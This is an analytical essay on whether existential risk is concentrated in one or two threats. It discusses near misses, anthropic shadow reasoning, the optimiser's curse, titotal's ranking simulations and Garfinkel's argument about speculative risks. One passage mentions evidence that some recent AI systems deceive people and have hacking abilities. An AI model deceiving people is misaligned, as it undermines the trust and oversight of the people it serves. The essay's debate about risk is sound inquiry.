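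Suppose one threat causes 90 disasters a century, each with a 1 in a million chance of becoming existential, and another causes one disaster a century with a 1 in 100 chance. The frequent threat causes 99% of the disasters, but the rare one accounts for 99% of the existential risk. The next three disasters would almost certainly all come from the frequent threat, so anyone who applied the table above would correctly conclude that existential risk was concentrated in one threat but would identify the wrong one.

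Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) note in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that ordinary biological threats have a historical record but existential ones have none. So they relied on an expert survey, earlier risk assessments and simple models instead, and called the results initial guesses.

Near misses seem more promising, because a nuclear crisis is closer to a nuclear war than an ordinary war is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to argue that human-made risks exceed natural ones. President Kennedy thought the chance of a nuclear war was between a third and a half. If 0.1% of such wars would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the highest natural extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered consistent with humanity's survival so far.

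The comparison slightly favours the argument because it sets the worst year of the nuclear age against an average over 200,000 years. If 1962 were the only dangerous year, the average risk since 1945 would be between 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 240,000 a year. That is above the tightest bound on natural risk, 1 in 870,000, but below the looser bound of 1 in 14,000. The conclusion may well be right, because there were other crises and natural risk could be lower than either bound. But it depends on Kennedy's impression and an assumed 0.1%, neither of which the near miss can confirm.

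A crisis that ends peacefully is also evidence that such crises tend to end peacefully. Suppose historians agree on four occasions when nuclear war was a real possibility. The chance of escaping all four is about 6% if each had a 50% chance of becoming a war, and 81% if each had a 5% chance. The peaceful outcomes therefore favour the 5% figure over the 50% figure by 13 to 1. More near misses mean a higher r, but surviving more of them lowers our estimate of the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

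Near misses are also hard to compare between threats because someone has to notice and record them. Governments watch closely for missile launches, and some of the false alarms have become public, but the staff of a laboratory may never learn that they narrowly avoided releasing a virus. Ranking threats by their known near misses would partly rank them by how well people monitor them.

### Should smaller versions come first?

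Tobias, a commenter on Aird's post who thought Ord's figures were too high, asked why the supposed new threats hadn't already killed a tenth of humanity occasionally. How much the absence of such disasters matters depends on how long a threat has existed and how much more common its smaller disasters should be than its largest ones.

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 per century. If we read that as the chance that one kills everybody, and assume their death tolls follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, engineered pandemics that kill at least a tenth of humanity would be ten times as common, or about one every three centuries. There would be an 85% chance of seeing none in fifty years, so Tobias's observation would hardly count against his estimate. But those that kill at least 0.1% of humanity would be a thousand times as common, and we should have seen about 17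 in fifty years. Nobody has confirmed even one, although scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. So if the power law is right and the danger has been constant, 1 in 30 is far too high.

A reply to Tobias used the same regress to attack his argument. If disasters become much more common at every step down in size, the lack of unknown dangers that kill even 0.1% of people implies that the existential risk from unknown dangers is almost zero. People could have reasoned this way in 1917, just before the great influenza pandemic, or in 1944, just before the atomic bomb, and would have been badly wrong.

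Both dates are weaker counterexamples to Tobias's reasoning than they sound. By 1917, plague had already killed much larger fractions of humanity than influenza was about to. Aird pointed out that a rate of one such pandemic every two centuries implies a 0.5% chance in any one year, and that one bad year in 200 wouldn't discredit a model with that rate. As for 1944, the first atomic bombs could not have killed everyone. Two of them destroyed cities, and decades of growing arsenals, tests and crises followed before a war could threaten the whole species. The person who proposed the dates accepted that they were poor examples and suggested AI and physics accidents instead, but neither of these has caused a catastrophe, so they can't show that Tobias's reasoning fails.

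The 1944 example does work on a smaller scale. Nuclear fission had not killed even a hundred people before it destroyed Hiroshima, so someone who judged its danger to cities by the deaths it had caused so far would have found nothing to worry about.

Anders Sandberg gives a better historical case in his blog post *Don't Worry*, named after a 1940 *Scientific American* article that reassured readers that uranium would not blow up New York. A French team had started a chain reaction, but it died out because the neutrons it released were too fast to split many more atoms. The team warned that this might be true only of their own experiment, with a large mass of uranium under water, but most scientists thought it was very likely true in general. Engineers then changed the conditions. They slowed the neutrons down to make a reactor, and used material that fast neutrons can split to make a bomb.

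Sandberg concludes that evidence of safety under known conditions extends to new ones only if nobody can change the conditions, or if the results change smoothly as the conditions do. This is a problem for Tobias's argument when applied to technologies that are still developing, but not when applied to asteroids, whose conditions people haven't changed. By Ord's figures, the chance of an impact in an average century is 1 in 6,000 for asteroids between one and ten kilometres across and 1 in 1.5 million for larger ones, so we should expect a smaller impact first, by odds of 250 to 1.

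Sandberg uses the absence of smaller versions to dismiss a threat he discusses half in jest, the summoning of a demon army. People who believe in demons generally think individuals can summon them one at a time, so if they were right, somebody should have done it on camera by now. The argument is convincing here because the theory behind the threat predicts small cases. For a runaway AI or a physics accident, the theory may predict no small cases, and then their absence isn't evidence either way.

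He also separates state risks, which last as long as we remain in some condition, from transition risks, which arise once, when something changes. An asteroid impact is a state risk. The first use of a dangerous new technology might be a transition risk, and even a long period before it would contain no catastrophes or warnings, however high the risk was going to be.

### The anthropic shadow

The reasoning so far treats our survival as ordinary evidence. Some researchers object that we could not have observed anything else, since nobody would be here to record a past extinction. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that the geological record therefore makes the deadliest events look rarer than they are. The "shadow" is the set of past events that would have prevented us from existing.

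Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption. It happens with probability P in each million years, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among worlds that still have people in them, the fraction that had the eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The true chance of the eruption is 1 in 2, so survivors who trusted their own history would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q falls towards zero, the factor grows without limit. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

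If this effect is real, it matters for each threat's share of the risk as well as for the total, because it hides the deadliest threats most. Ćirković and colleagues apply it to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares, to the extent that we estimate their frequency from traces on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere is less affected. For instance, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, and our existence doesn't depend on what they find. Ćirković and colleagues say little about human-made threats, because the distant past usually contains no evidence about them.

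*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that the factor of 5.5 is the wrong quantity to use. We want to estimate the chance of an eruption from the record, but the factor describes the record that survivors should expect if they already know that chance.

Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which they survived. Any eruption had a 10% chance of leaving survivors, and they want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

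- The fact that they are alive favours 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1, because frequent eruptions would probably have killed them.
- Given that they are alive, the one eruption favours 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1, because survivors tend to come from worlds that had unusually few eruptions.
- Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1.

Ignoring survival and treating the eruptions as tosses of a biased coin would also give exactly 72 to 1. Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on the 4 to 1, which is real, but leave out the 280 to 1. Thomas shows that the two effects always cancel in this way. Once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance that we survived them all depends on how deadly eruptions are, not on how often they happen.

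He supports this with a thought experiment about Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth. Her existence didn't depend on terrestrial volcanoes, so she could have observed the Earth whether or not life there survived. She sees the same eruptions as Jack, who lives on Earth, and both know that life there survived. Jill should clearly take the record at face value. Jack has the same information, apart from knowing that he is Jack, so he should reach the same conclusion.

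The shadow argument gets much of its appeal from cases like a fishing net with six-inch holes. If the net catches only large fish, we learn nothing about small ones. Thomas replies that we learn nothing because we assume the size of the holes is unrelated to the fish. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be evidence that there were no small fish. Our existence is like the holes in the second net, because it would have been less likely if fatal eruptions were common.

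This is still open to dispute, as Thomas expects. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and according to some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world, merely learning who you are should shift your beliefs towards worlds with fewer people. The doomsday argument relies on such reasoning. Thomas thinks that in ordinary situations we should match our beliefs to known chances, regardless of what someone with no idea who or where they are should believe. That seems sensible, because otherwise even a coin toss would need special treatment whenever the result affected the number of future people. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also concludes that the naive approach is probably fine.

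The bound on natural extinction hardly depends on who is right. To address the objection, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recalculated their bounds on the assumption that humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. If the extinction rate were very high, the few species that reached science would have done so unusually early, and their history would be shorter than our 200,000 years.

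The bound fails only if the step takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years, so that no species can complete it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Signs of modern behaviour, including artwork and advanced tools, appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing seems to have varied greatly. Thomas thinks even the small correction is a mistake, because it takes for granted that humans lived long enough to become observers, when that is part of the evidence. Counting that survival as evidence cancels the correction and restores the original bound.

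The dispute matters little for recent threats, because a short record of survival is weak evidence even if it counts. If Thomas is right, the last 81 years weakly bound the risk from nuclear weapons, whereas if the anthropic shadow is real, they don't bound the risk of extinction at all. Either way, survival can't show how a given total risk is divided among threats of the same age.

### When the leading threat changes

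The example with three catastrophes assumed that the shares stay the same from one event to the next, but they probably change over a long history. In Steinhardt's data, epidemics account for 70% of the total fraction of humanity killed over the whole period, but only 31% since 1500.

Suppose ten eras have the same total risk, and in each era a different threat accounts for 80% of the risk while the other nine split the rest equally. Risk is highly concentrated within each era, with an effective number of threats of 1.6. But each threat dominates only one era, so its average share across all ten is (80% + 9 × 2.2%)/10, or 10%. Someone who pooled catastrophes from all ten eras would find them spread evenly over ten threats and might conclude that risk had never been concentrated.

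If a different threat leads in each era, three catastrophes from three different eras have an 88% chance of having three different causes, compared with 72% if risk is always evenly spread. Three different causes are therefore slightly better evidence for a series of temporary leaders than for an even spread, although they are 8 to 1 evidence against a permanent leader. To distinguish temporary leaders from an even spread, we would need several events from the same era, but a species that suffered several existential catastrophes in one era would probably be unable to record them.

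In March 2022, in the discussion that Eevee🔹 started, a commenter called weeatquince proposed such a series for the future. The largest existential risk would be nuclear war for the next one to three years, AI for years 4 to 20, either AI or human-made pandemics for years 21 to 50, and unknown threats after that. Weeatquince argued briefly that AI was not close enough to be the main danger in the first three years, and that it would be most dangerous if it arrived quickly, before people had time to make it safe. The ability to make deadly viruses, in this view, would spread more gradually. For the period after fifty years, weeatquince thought it "hubris" to expect today's largest risks still to be the largest.

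The first of those periods has now passed without a nuclear war, but that is almost no evidence on whether nuclear war was the right choice for the largest risk. Even the largest risk in a three-year period can be small, and survival was likely whichever threat it was.

Estimates for a whole century, like the historical record, can hide changes in which threat is largest. If four threats each accounted for 80% of the risk for 25 years in turn, while the other three split the remaining 20% equally, a table for the century would show each at 25%. The effective number of threats would be 4 for the century and about 1.5 at any given time.

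## Whether error and selection make risk look concentrated

Published lists give the largest shares of existential risk to threats with little direct evidence behind them, such as AI and unforeseen dangers. The true probabilities may be distributed that way, but ranking noisy estimates can produce the same pattern by itself, because threats whose risk is greatly overestimated tend to end up at the top.

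### The optimiser's curse

Suppose two threats each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The larger estimate is too high unless both are too low, so it is ten times too high in three cases out of four. In half of all cases, one estimate is too high and the other too low, so one threat appears to account for 99% of the combined risk even though the two are equal.

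Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their simplest illustration, which the EA Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The largest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate.

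True differences between the options weaken the effect, because it takes a larger error to change their order. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, if the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 and the best option ranks first 73% of the time. If they are three apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in a simulation, which made the effect seem to fade faster than it does. For existential threats, the strength of the effect depends heavily on whether the errors are larger than the true differences.

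### titotal's simulation

In June 2026, titotal simulated someone ranking existential threats. The model has four steps:

1. Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law with a density exponent of 2 (a tail exponent of 1) and a minimum of 1 in 10 million. The largest of the hundred is typically about 1 in 100,000.
2. Multiply each probability by a random error factor to get an estimate. The error follows a bell curve in orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of two, so about 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Set any estimate above 100% to 100%.
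3. Rank the estimates and compare the top one with that threat's true probability.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.

In the median run, the top estimate is about 60,000 times too high. In one run that titotal shows, the top threat appears to have a 6.64% chance of destroying humanity, while its true probability is about 1 in 5 million.

The threats' true probabilities have a standard deviation of only 0.43 orders of magnitude, compared with two for the errors, so error accounts for about 95% of the variance in the estimates. titotal then changed one setting at a time.

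| Change to the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| None | about 60,000 times |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | about 1 million times |
| Errors one order of magnitude smaller or larger | about 100 times lower or higher |
| Density exponent of 4 | little change |
| Density exponent of 1.5 | noticeably lower |
| Every threat underestimated by an average factor of 1,000 | still about 10 times |

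Estimating more threats creates more chances of an extreme error. Ord's table has only eleven entries, but titotal argues that the count should include threats people considered briefly and dismissed, since a different rough calculation might have put them on the list. That is reasonable, but nobody knows whether the right number is 30 or 300. titotal could produce an underestimate only by assuming ten threats, small errors, a very heavy tail and a strong bias towards low estimates all at once.

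### From one overestimate to unequal shares

titotal's result is about the size of the top estimate, but the same errors distort the shares. If errors are independent of the true probabilities, their variances add in orders of magnitude. A true standard deviation of *t* and an error of *e* give estimates with a standard deviation of √(t² + e²), which is always larger than *t*.

If the true probabilities of ten threats follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the largest threat typically holds 36% of the risk, and the effective number of threats is 4.9. If the estimates of those probabilities have errors with a standard deviation of 0.87 orders of magnitude, the estimates themselves have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The largest threat then appears to hold 64% of the risk, and the effective number of threats appears to be 2.2.

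The distortion is greater in titotal's default model. The largest of the hundred threats typically holds 19% of the true risk, and the effective number of threats is 16. In the same typical-value calculation for the estimates, the largest threat holds about 63% of the risk and the effective number is about 2.3. Someone relying on those estimates would see a list about as concentrated as Ord's, but would overestimate the concentration and usually misidentify the largest threat.

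If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the order of the threats and their shares of the total risk are still correct. Other errors make risk look less concentrated. titotal describes an imaginary friend, Ed, who puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because he knows little about volcanoes and thinks a lower number would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. People who reason like Ed raise their estimates for all improbable threats towards 5%, which narrows the gaps between them.

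Ord's top estimates are closer together than errors of two orders of magnitude would suggest. The top estimate is typically around twenty times the fourth in titotal's default model, but only five times the fourth in Ord's table. This is only a weak test, because Ord's rows are broad categories and the model's gaps vary a lot from run to run. But it is a reason to suspect that Ord's errors are smaller than those in the model, or that he avoided extreme answers.

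#### Threats with more evidence and less

In another version of the model, titotal divided the hundred threats into 50 "grounded" ones, with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 "speculative" ones, with errors of two. The true probabilities of both kinds came from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous. The speculative threat therefore appeared to account for over 99% of the two threats' combined risk, when its true share was about 20%.

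titotal points out that 175 is more than the factor of 100 between Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war. Someone who considered the AI estimate much less certain could therefore accept Ord's numbers and still conclude that nuclear war was the bigger threat. The comparison is loose, though, because the 175 comes from picking the worst-looking of 50 speculative threats. With five threats of each kind, the apparent gap would be only about tenfold. How far to discount AI's lead thus depends on how many equally speculative dangers people looked at before settling on AI, and no one has counted them.

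### Are the errors too large and the threats too similar?

The commenter dan.pandori objected that titotal had made the real threats too similar and the errors too large, and thought these two choices fully explained the result. In reply, titotal lowered the density exponent to 1.5 and the standard deviation of the errors to 1.5 orders of magnitude. With these settings, the top estimate in one run was about 10,000 times too high, and the median overestimate across many runs was more than 100-fold.

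The overestimate therefore persists under more moderate settings, although it is several hundred times smaller. But with a density exponent of 1.5, the risk really is concentrated. The largest of a hundred threats typically holds 61% of the risk and would appear to hold about 66%. Errors then inflate the leading estimate and can put the wrong threat at the top, but they hardly change how concentrated the risk looks. Defending published estimates on the grounds that threats differ enormously therefore means accepting that risk is concentrated, and most of the concentration can be an illusion only if the true differences are small compared with the errors.

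titotal took the size of the errors from the spread of answers in surveys, where people differ by many orders of magnitude. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error. If 88 people each made independent errors of two orders of magnitude, their average answer, also measured in orders of magnitude, would have an error of only 0.2. If half the variance came from mistakes that they all shared, the average would still have an error of 1.4. Errors can also be larger than the spread of answers suggests, because a group that agrees can be wrong together. Surveys can't tell us how much of the error is shared, so they leave open whether a published median belongs in the model with an error of 0.2 or of two.

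### Does the model exclude serious threats?

Another commenter correctly objected that the model assumes almost no threats have a high true probability. With titotal's settings, the chance that any of the hundred threats has a true probability above 1 in 100 is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that any exceeds Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is about 1 in 10,000. Anyone who starts with that belief will dismiss a high estimate.

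titotal chose the minimum probability of 1 in 10 million so that the simulated estimates would resemble published ones, with the top threat at around 5%. There is a reasonable argument behind this. If people's errors really are two orders of magnitude, and the true probabilities were a thousand times higher, then somebody ranking a hundred threats would usually put at least one near 100%. Published lists of threats don't look like that, so the true probabilities must be lower. But the inference works only if the errors are that large and the estimator doesn't hold back from extreme answers. With small errors, a published estimate of 10% would be decent evidence of a true probability near 10%.

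The model also assumes that nobody has already adjusted the estimate. A forecaster who starts by assuming that most supposed threats are harmless, and then raises the probability only as far as the evidence justifies, has already made the correction. Applying it again would make the estimate too low. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal looked for signs that people who estimate existential risk make such adjustments and found none. By contrast, titotal reports that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the estimate rests mainly on one experiment. Some forecasters of existential risk may lower their figures informally, as titotal allows, but it would be a coincidence if they lowered them by the right amount.

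### Agreement between experts, and other evidence

AI, nuclear war and pandemics lead many groups' lists of threats. If errors decided the ranking, different groups should put different threats first, as different runs of the model do. titotal replies that the groups are not independent. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, ranked a war fought with nanotechnology as the top threat and expected it by 2015. A few years later he became convinced that AI was worse. He and Bostrom influenced the effective altruism movement, and Ord had worked alongside Bostrom. An early overestimate could have spread through these connections. In titotal's hypothetical example, a prominent researcher guesses 5% for a new threat, others anchor on that number, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position.

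The selection may happen before anyone estimates a probability. The forecaster Nuño Sempere distrusts high estimates of AI risk partly because he thinks selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on. If many clever people look for ways AI could kill everyone and few look for reasons it couldn't, a careful reader of their arguments will come away too worried. The same point applies to people who say they estimated only AI risk and never ranked any threats. titotal replies that interviewers ask them about AI rather than supervolcanoes because somebody else's ranking put AI near the top.

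A critic doubted that this history fully explains the worry about AI, since AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and scientists in China, came to it from quite different intellectual backgrounds. Few of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had links to effective altruism, and their median still put AI first among the listed extinction threats, which is evidence against an error confined to that community. But they had spent months reading the experts' arguments, so their forecasts were not independent, and their figure for AI was about an eighth of the AI experts'. titotal concedes that it is harder to tell a similar story about nuclear risk, which is a reason to give the nuclear estimate more credence.

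The same critic pointed to evidence that doesn't depend on rankings, such as the hacking abilities of recent AI systems and signs that some of them deceive people. Such evidence can reduce the error in an estimate, and even a modest reduction helps. When titotal cut the errors from two orders of magnitude to one, the true probability of the top-ranked threat rose about tenfold, because more dangerous threats reached the top of the ranking. titotal doubts that evidence about AI can reduce the error that far, because no experiment tests the probability of extinction directly and the tournament's debates changed few minds. Even if discussion reduced a 50,000-fold overestimate by a factor of 100, the estimate would still be 500 times too high. But an estimate can improve without a direct test. Learning that AI systems can break into computers rules out some of the ways AI could have turned out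 harmless, although it is little help in estimating how likely a catastrophe is to kill everyone.

titotal also considers the objection that reducing an estimate by several orders of magnitude on purely statistical grounds amounts to changing one's mind without new information. The reply is that coming first in a noisy ranking is itself information. Companies bidding in an auction bid less than they think the item is worth for the same reason. If they win, they have learned that everyone else valued it less.

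### Correcting two estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to average each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have believed about a threat of that kind before examining it. As titotal explains, the weight on the estimate is

α = 1 / (1 + (e/t)²)

where *e* is the standard deviation of the error and *t* is the standard deviation of the true values. The prior gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. If the errors are as large as the true differences, the estimate and the prior count equally.

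Errors in existential risk estimates are multiplicative, so we should apply the formula to orders of magnitude. Suppose the prior is centred on 1 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Threat A has an estimate of 1 in 1,000 with an error of one order, and threat B has an estimate of 1 in 10 with an error of two. A's estimate is two orders above the prior's centre, and the formula keeps 69% of that distance. B's is four orders above, and the formula keeps 36%.

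| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Standard deviation of the error, in orders of magnitude | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on the estimate (α) | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Corrected median | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Remaining standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Expected probability, with values above 1 set to 1 | 1 in 660 | 1 in 114 |

Before the correction, B looked a hundred times as dangerous as A. The corrected medians are almost equal, but B's expected probability is still about six times A's.

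The medians and averages differ because we remain much less certain about B. There is a 1.6% chance that B's true probability is above 1 in 10, and this chance accounts for about 62% of B's expected probability. For A, the chance is less than 0.1%. Equally large errors in the other direction can't compensate, because very low values barely affect an average. If probabilities weren't capped at 1, B would be about eight times as dangerous as A.

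The correction cuts B's estimate more than tenfold but removes only some of the apparent concentration, since B's share of the pair's risk falls from 99% to 85%. These shares come from the averages because medians don't generally sum to the median of the total. The medians would suggest a share of 53%.

titotal's headline figure is also a comparison with the typical case. In the default model, a top-ranked threat with an estimate of 2.5% typically has a true probability of about 1 in 2.7 million, which makes the estimate about 67,000 times too high. But its *average* true probability is about 1 in 58,000, because a few such threats really are dangerous. Against that average, the estimate is about 1,500 times too high. That is still a huge error, but anyone using expected probabilities to set priorities should reduce the estimate by the smaller factor.

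The result also depends heavily on the prior. If the true probabilities have a standard deviation of only half an order of magnitude, close to titotal's default, A's expected probability is about 1 in 23,000 and B's is 1 in 31,000. The ranking reverses, and the risk is split 57 to 43. To make the correction, we have to assume how much threats differ, which is most of what the dispute about concentration is over. Among other difficulties, titotal notes that nobody sees the true errors, estimates share mistakes, and the formula assumes bell curves.

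### Is the top-ranked threat still the best choice?

Correcting for the optimiser's curse doesn't always change what people should do. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is that people expect too much of what they choose, not that they choose badly. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and share a prior, the correction moves them the same proportion of the way towards it, so their order stays the same. The top threat is then probably less dangerous than it looks, but no other threat on the list is a better one to prioritise.

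Unequal uncertainty can change how options rank. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the claim that, if the reliability of estimates varies enough, picking the highest will predictably lead to the wrong choice. titotal simulated this with 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones whose estimates had errors four times as large. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong pick. Choosing the well-studied charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the speculative charity with the highest estimate.

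The charity result doesn't carry over directly to existential threats. titotal used normal distributions for the charities, where uncertainty about the true value doesn't raise its average. Uncertainty does raise the average when probabilities vary by orders of magnitude, which is why B stayed ahead of A. After a proper correction, a speculative threat can therefore still rank first or fall behind, depending on the prior.

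Several readers thought the curse was at least a reason to spread effort over many threats. One reader replied that this doesn't follow, because when the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate still has the highest expected value. titotal had found the same for equally uncertain charities. Dividing the money among the top few reduced the overestimate but also saved fewer lives. A better reason to spread effort is that the first researcher to work on a threat usually achieves more than the thousandth.

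### Worrying about what is hard to analyse

AI and engineered pandemics could also lead the lists because people know less about them, even if no one has made a mistake. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that if we initially give a serious-sounding danger a 10% chance of being a major existential risk, studying it thoroughly would have a 90% chance of leaving us less worried. We can do much of that study for climate change, using tested models and records of past temperature changes, but for AI we have to rely on rough analogies and abstract arguments with ambiguous terms. Our worry about climate change therefore tends to fall, while our worry about AI stays near where it started.

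Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays. The player never sees the payouts but can ask the manufacturer about one of the machines, because it has a model number. That machine will most likely turn out to be worthless, while the other keeps its 10% chance. The player should then prefer the other machine, even though it probably doesn't pay either.

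This process can concentrate risk without any error. Suppose there are six threats, each with a 10% chance of being major, and that all major threats are equally dangerous and the rest harmless. At first each holds a sixth of the expected risk, and the effective number of threats is 6. Researchers then find out whether four of them are major. There is a 66% chance that all four are harmless, in which case the other two hold all the expected risk and the effective number is 2. If exactly one of the four is major, it holds 83% of the expected risk and the effective number is 1.4. Research makes the expected risk more concentrated in every case, because people now know more about some threats than about others.

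When the four prove harmless, there is still an 81% chance that neither of the other two is major. Later observers would then probably think people had worried too much, as Garfinkel accepts. But that outcome would not show that the worry was unreasonable, just as a house never burning down does not show that insuring it was a mistake.

Garfinkel's argument and the optimiser's curse both predict that the leading threats will be the hardest to analyse, so seeing that pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. titotal treats a high number as a noisy estimate that people should discount, whereas Garfinkel's 10% is what a reasonable person believes after allowing for ignorance. That 10% needs no further discount if about one in ten such dangers would turn out to be major.

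A commenter on Garfinkel's post doubted that. So many things sound like possible threats to humanity, the commenter argued, that study would probably lower the estimated risk from about 99% of them to 1% or less. Even if the other 1% were certain to kill everyone, the right starting estimate would be only about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant just the most plausible few, such as nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation, and that he would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybee populations. He also said that some people seem to start near 50% for AI and wait for evidence to lower it, while he and others start low and need persuading.

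Lowering the starting estimate for every threat from 10% to 2% would cut the total risk to a fifth but leave each threat's share of it unchanged. The unsettled threats would still have the largest shares once researchers had ruled out the others. The shares would change if people started with a higher estimate for AI than for other dangers without a good reason, and the concentration would then partly reflect that error.

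Past scares are weak evidence about which starting figure is right. Garfinkel's example is overpopulation, which many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s thought might soon be catastrophic but which turned out not to be a major existential risk. Nanotechnology, joint first in the 2008 Oxford survey, is only one of five items in Ord's category of other anthropogenic risks. Even if we count both as false alarms, the chance of two in a row is 96% if the right figure is 2% and 81% if it is 10%, so they favour the lower figure by only 1.2 to 1.

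## Whether near-term risk lies in one or two threats

Even people who distrust the published rankings need some view of the next ten to thirty years, because that is the period in which their decisions have the most predictable effects. The argument that one or two new technologies dominate this period has four steps:

1. The probabilities of existential threats differ by orders of magnitude.
2. Only a few threats could cause an existential catastrophe within the next few decades.
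3. One or two threats therefore hold most of the near-term risk.
4. Those threats are new technologies, chiefly AI and engineered pathogens.

The claim that threats differ greatly in probability rests on general reasoning, mainly that several defences have to fail before humanity dies out. Even if it is true, risk need not be concentrated in one or two threats. Suppose five threats each have a 1% chance of ending humanity and five others each have a 1 in a million chance. The probabilities span four orders of magnitude, but the top two threats account for only about 40% of the risk.

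The conclusion depends more on the claim that few threats could cause an existential catastrophe soon. However the risk is divided, the two largest threats account for at least half of it if only four could do so, and at least two thirds if only three could. General reasoning supports part of this claim, since our long survival shows that natural threats contribute very little risk in any thirty-year period. But we need evidence about each technology to know whether it could be dangerous within thirty years, and the count also depends on whether AI is one threat or several.

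Fewer threats could contribute to existential risk over a short period. If climate change, other environmental damage, unforeseen dangers and Ord's category of other anthropogenic risks pose no existential risk until later, the remaining threats would make up all of the near-term risk. In the proportions Ord gives them, AI would account for 74% of it, and AI and engineered pandemics together for 99%.

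The last step depends entirely on evidence about particular threats, because the earlier steps could all be true even if nuclear war were the main danger.

### Five years or twenty

Suppose nuclear war has a 0.01% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year. Suppose also that a new technology has no chance of causing one for the first five years, then a 0.2% chance each year from year 6 to year 20, after which people have made it safe.

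| Period | Risk from nuclear war | Risk from the technology | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.05% | 0 | Nuclear war, 100% | 1.0 |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 1.0% | Technology, 91% | 1.2 |
| 20 years | 0.2% | 3.0% | Technology, 94% | 1.1 |
| 100 years | 1.0% | 3.0% | Technology, 75% | 1.6 |
| 300 years | 3.0% | 3.0% | Equal, 50% each | 2.0 |

Risk is concentrated over both five years and twenty, but in different threats. Two people who agree on every annual probability could therefore name different leading threats if one is planning a five-year grant and the other a career.

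The five-year answer is also fragile because it assumes we know when the technology becomes dangerous. If there is a 5% chance that it is already as dangerous as it will be in year 6, its expected risk over the next five years equals that of nuclear war. If the chance is 20%, the technology accounts for 80% of the five-year risk. Ranking nuclear war first for the next few years, as weeatquince did in 2022, requires being very confident that the technology will not become dangerous early.

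Calendar years may be the wrong unit for measuring how often catastrophes occur. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt notes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If catastrophes came at a steady rate per doubling, a decade now would contain many more than a decade in the Middle Ages. He hasn't seen this pattern in his data so far, but thinks someone should examine it in more detail.

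### Almost all of the risk in new technology

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped develop the three layers of defence, stated a strong version of the last step in a comment on Grilo's *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* (2024). Grilo had listed very low annual probabilities of extinction, such as 6 in a trillion for nuclear war. Cotton-Barratt had not studied these numbers closely, but they did not seem crazy to him for the world as it was. However, he attributed almost all of the extinction risk in a given year to some powerful new technology, and the small remainder to the wilder astrophysical disasters and the rise of an ideology that somehow led to extinction.

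His reason was that a new technology could act as a dragon king, with a mechanism of its own. He conceded that he had no data on catastrophes of that size, but thought it prudent to worry about a mechanism nobody could rule out, even if that might waste some resources. Grilo replied that his own estimates already allowed for unknown unknowns and would otherwise have been many orders of magnitude lower.

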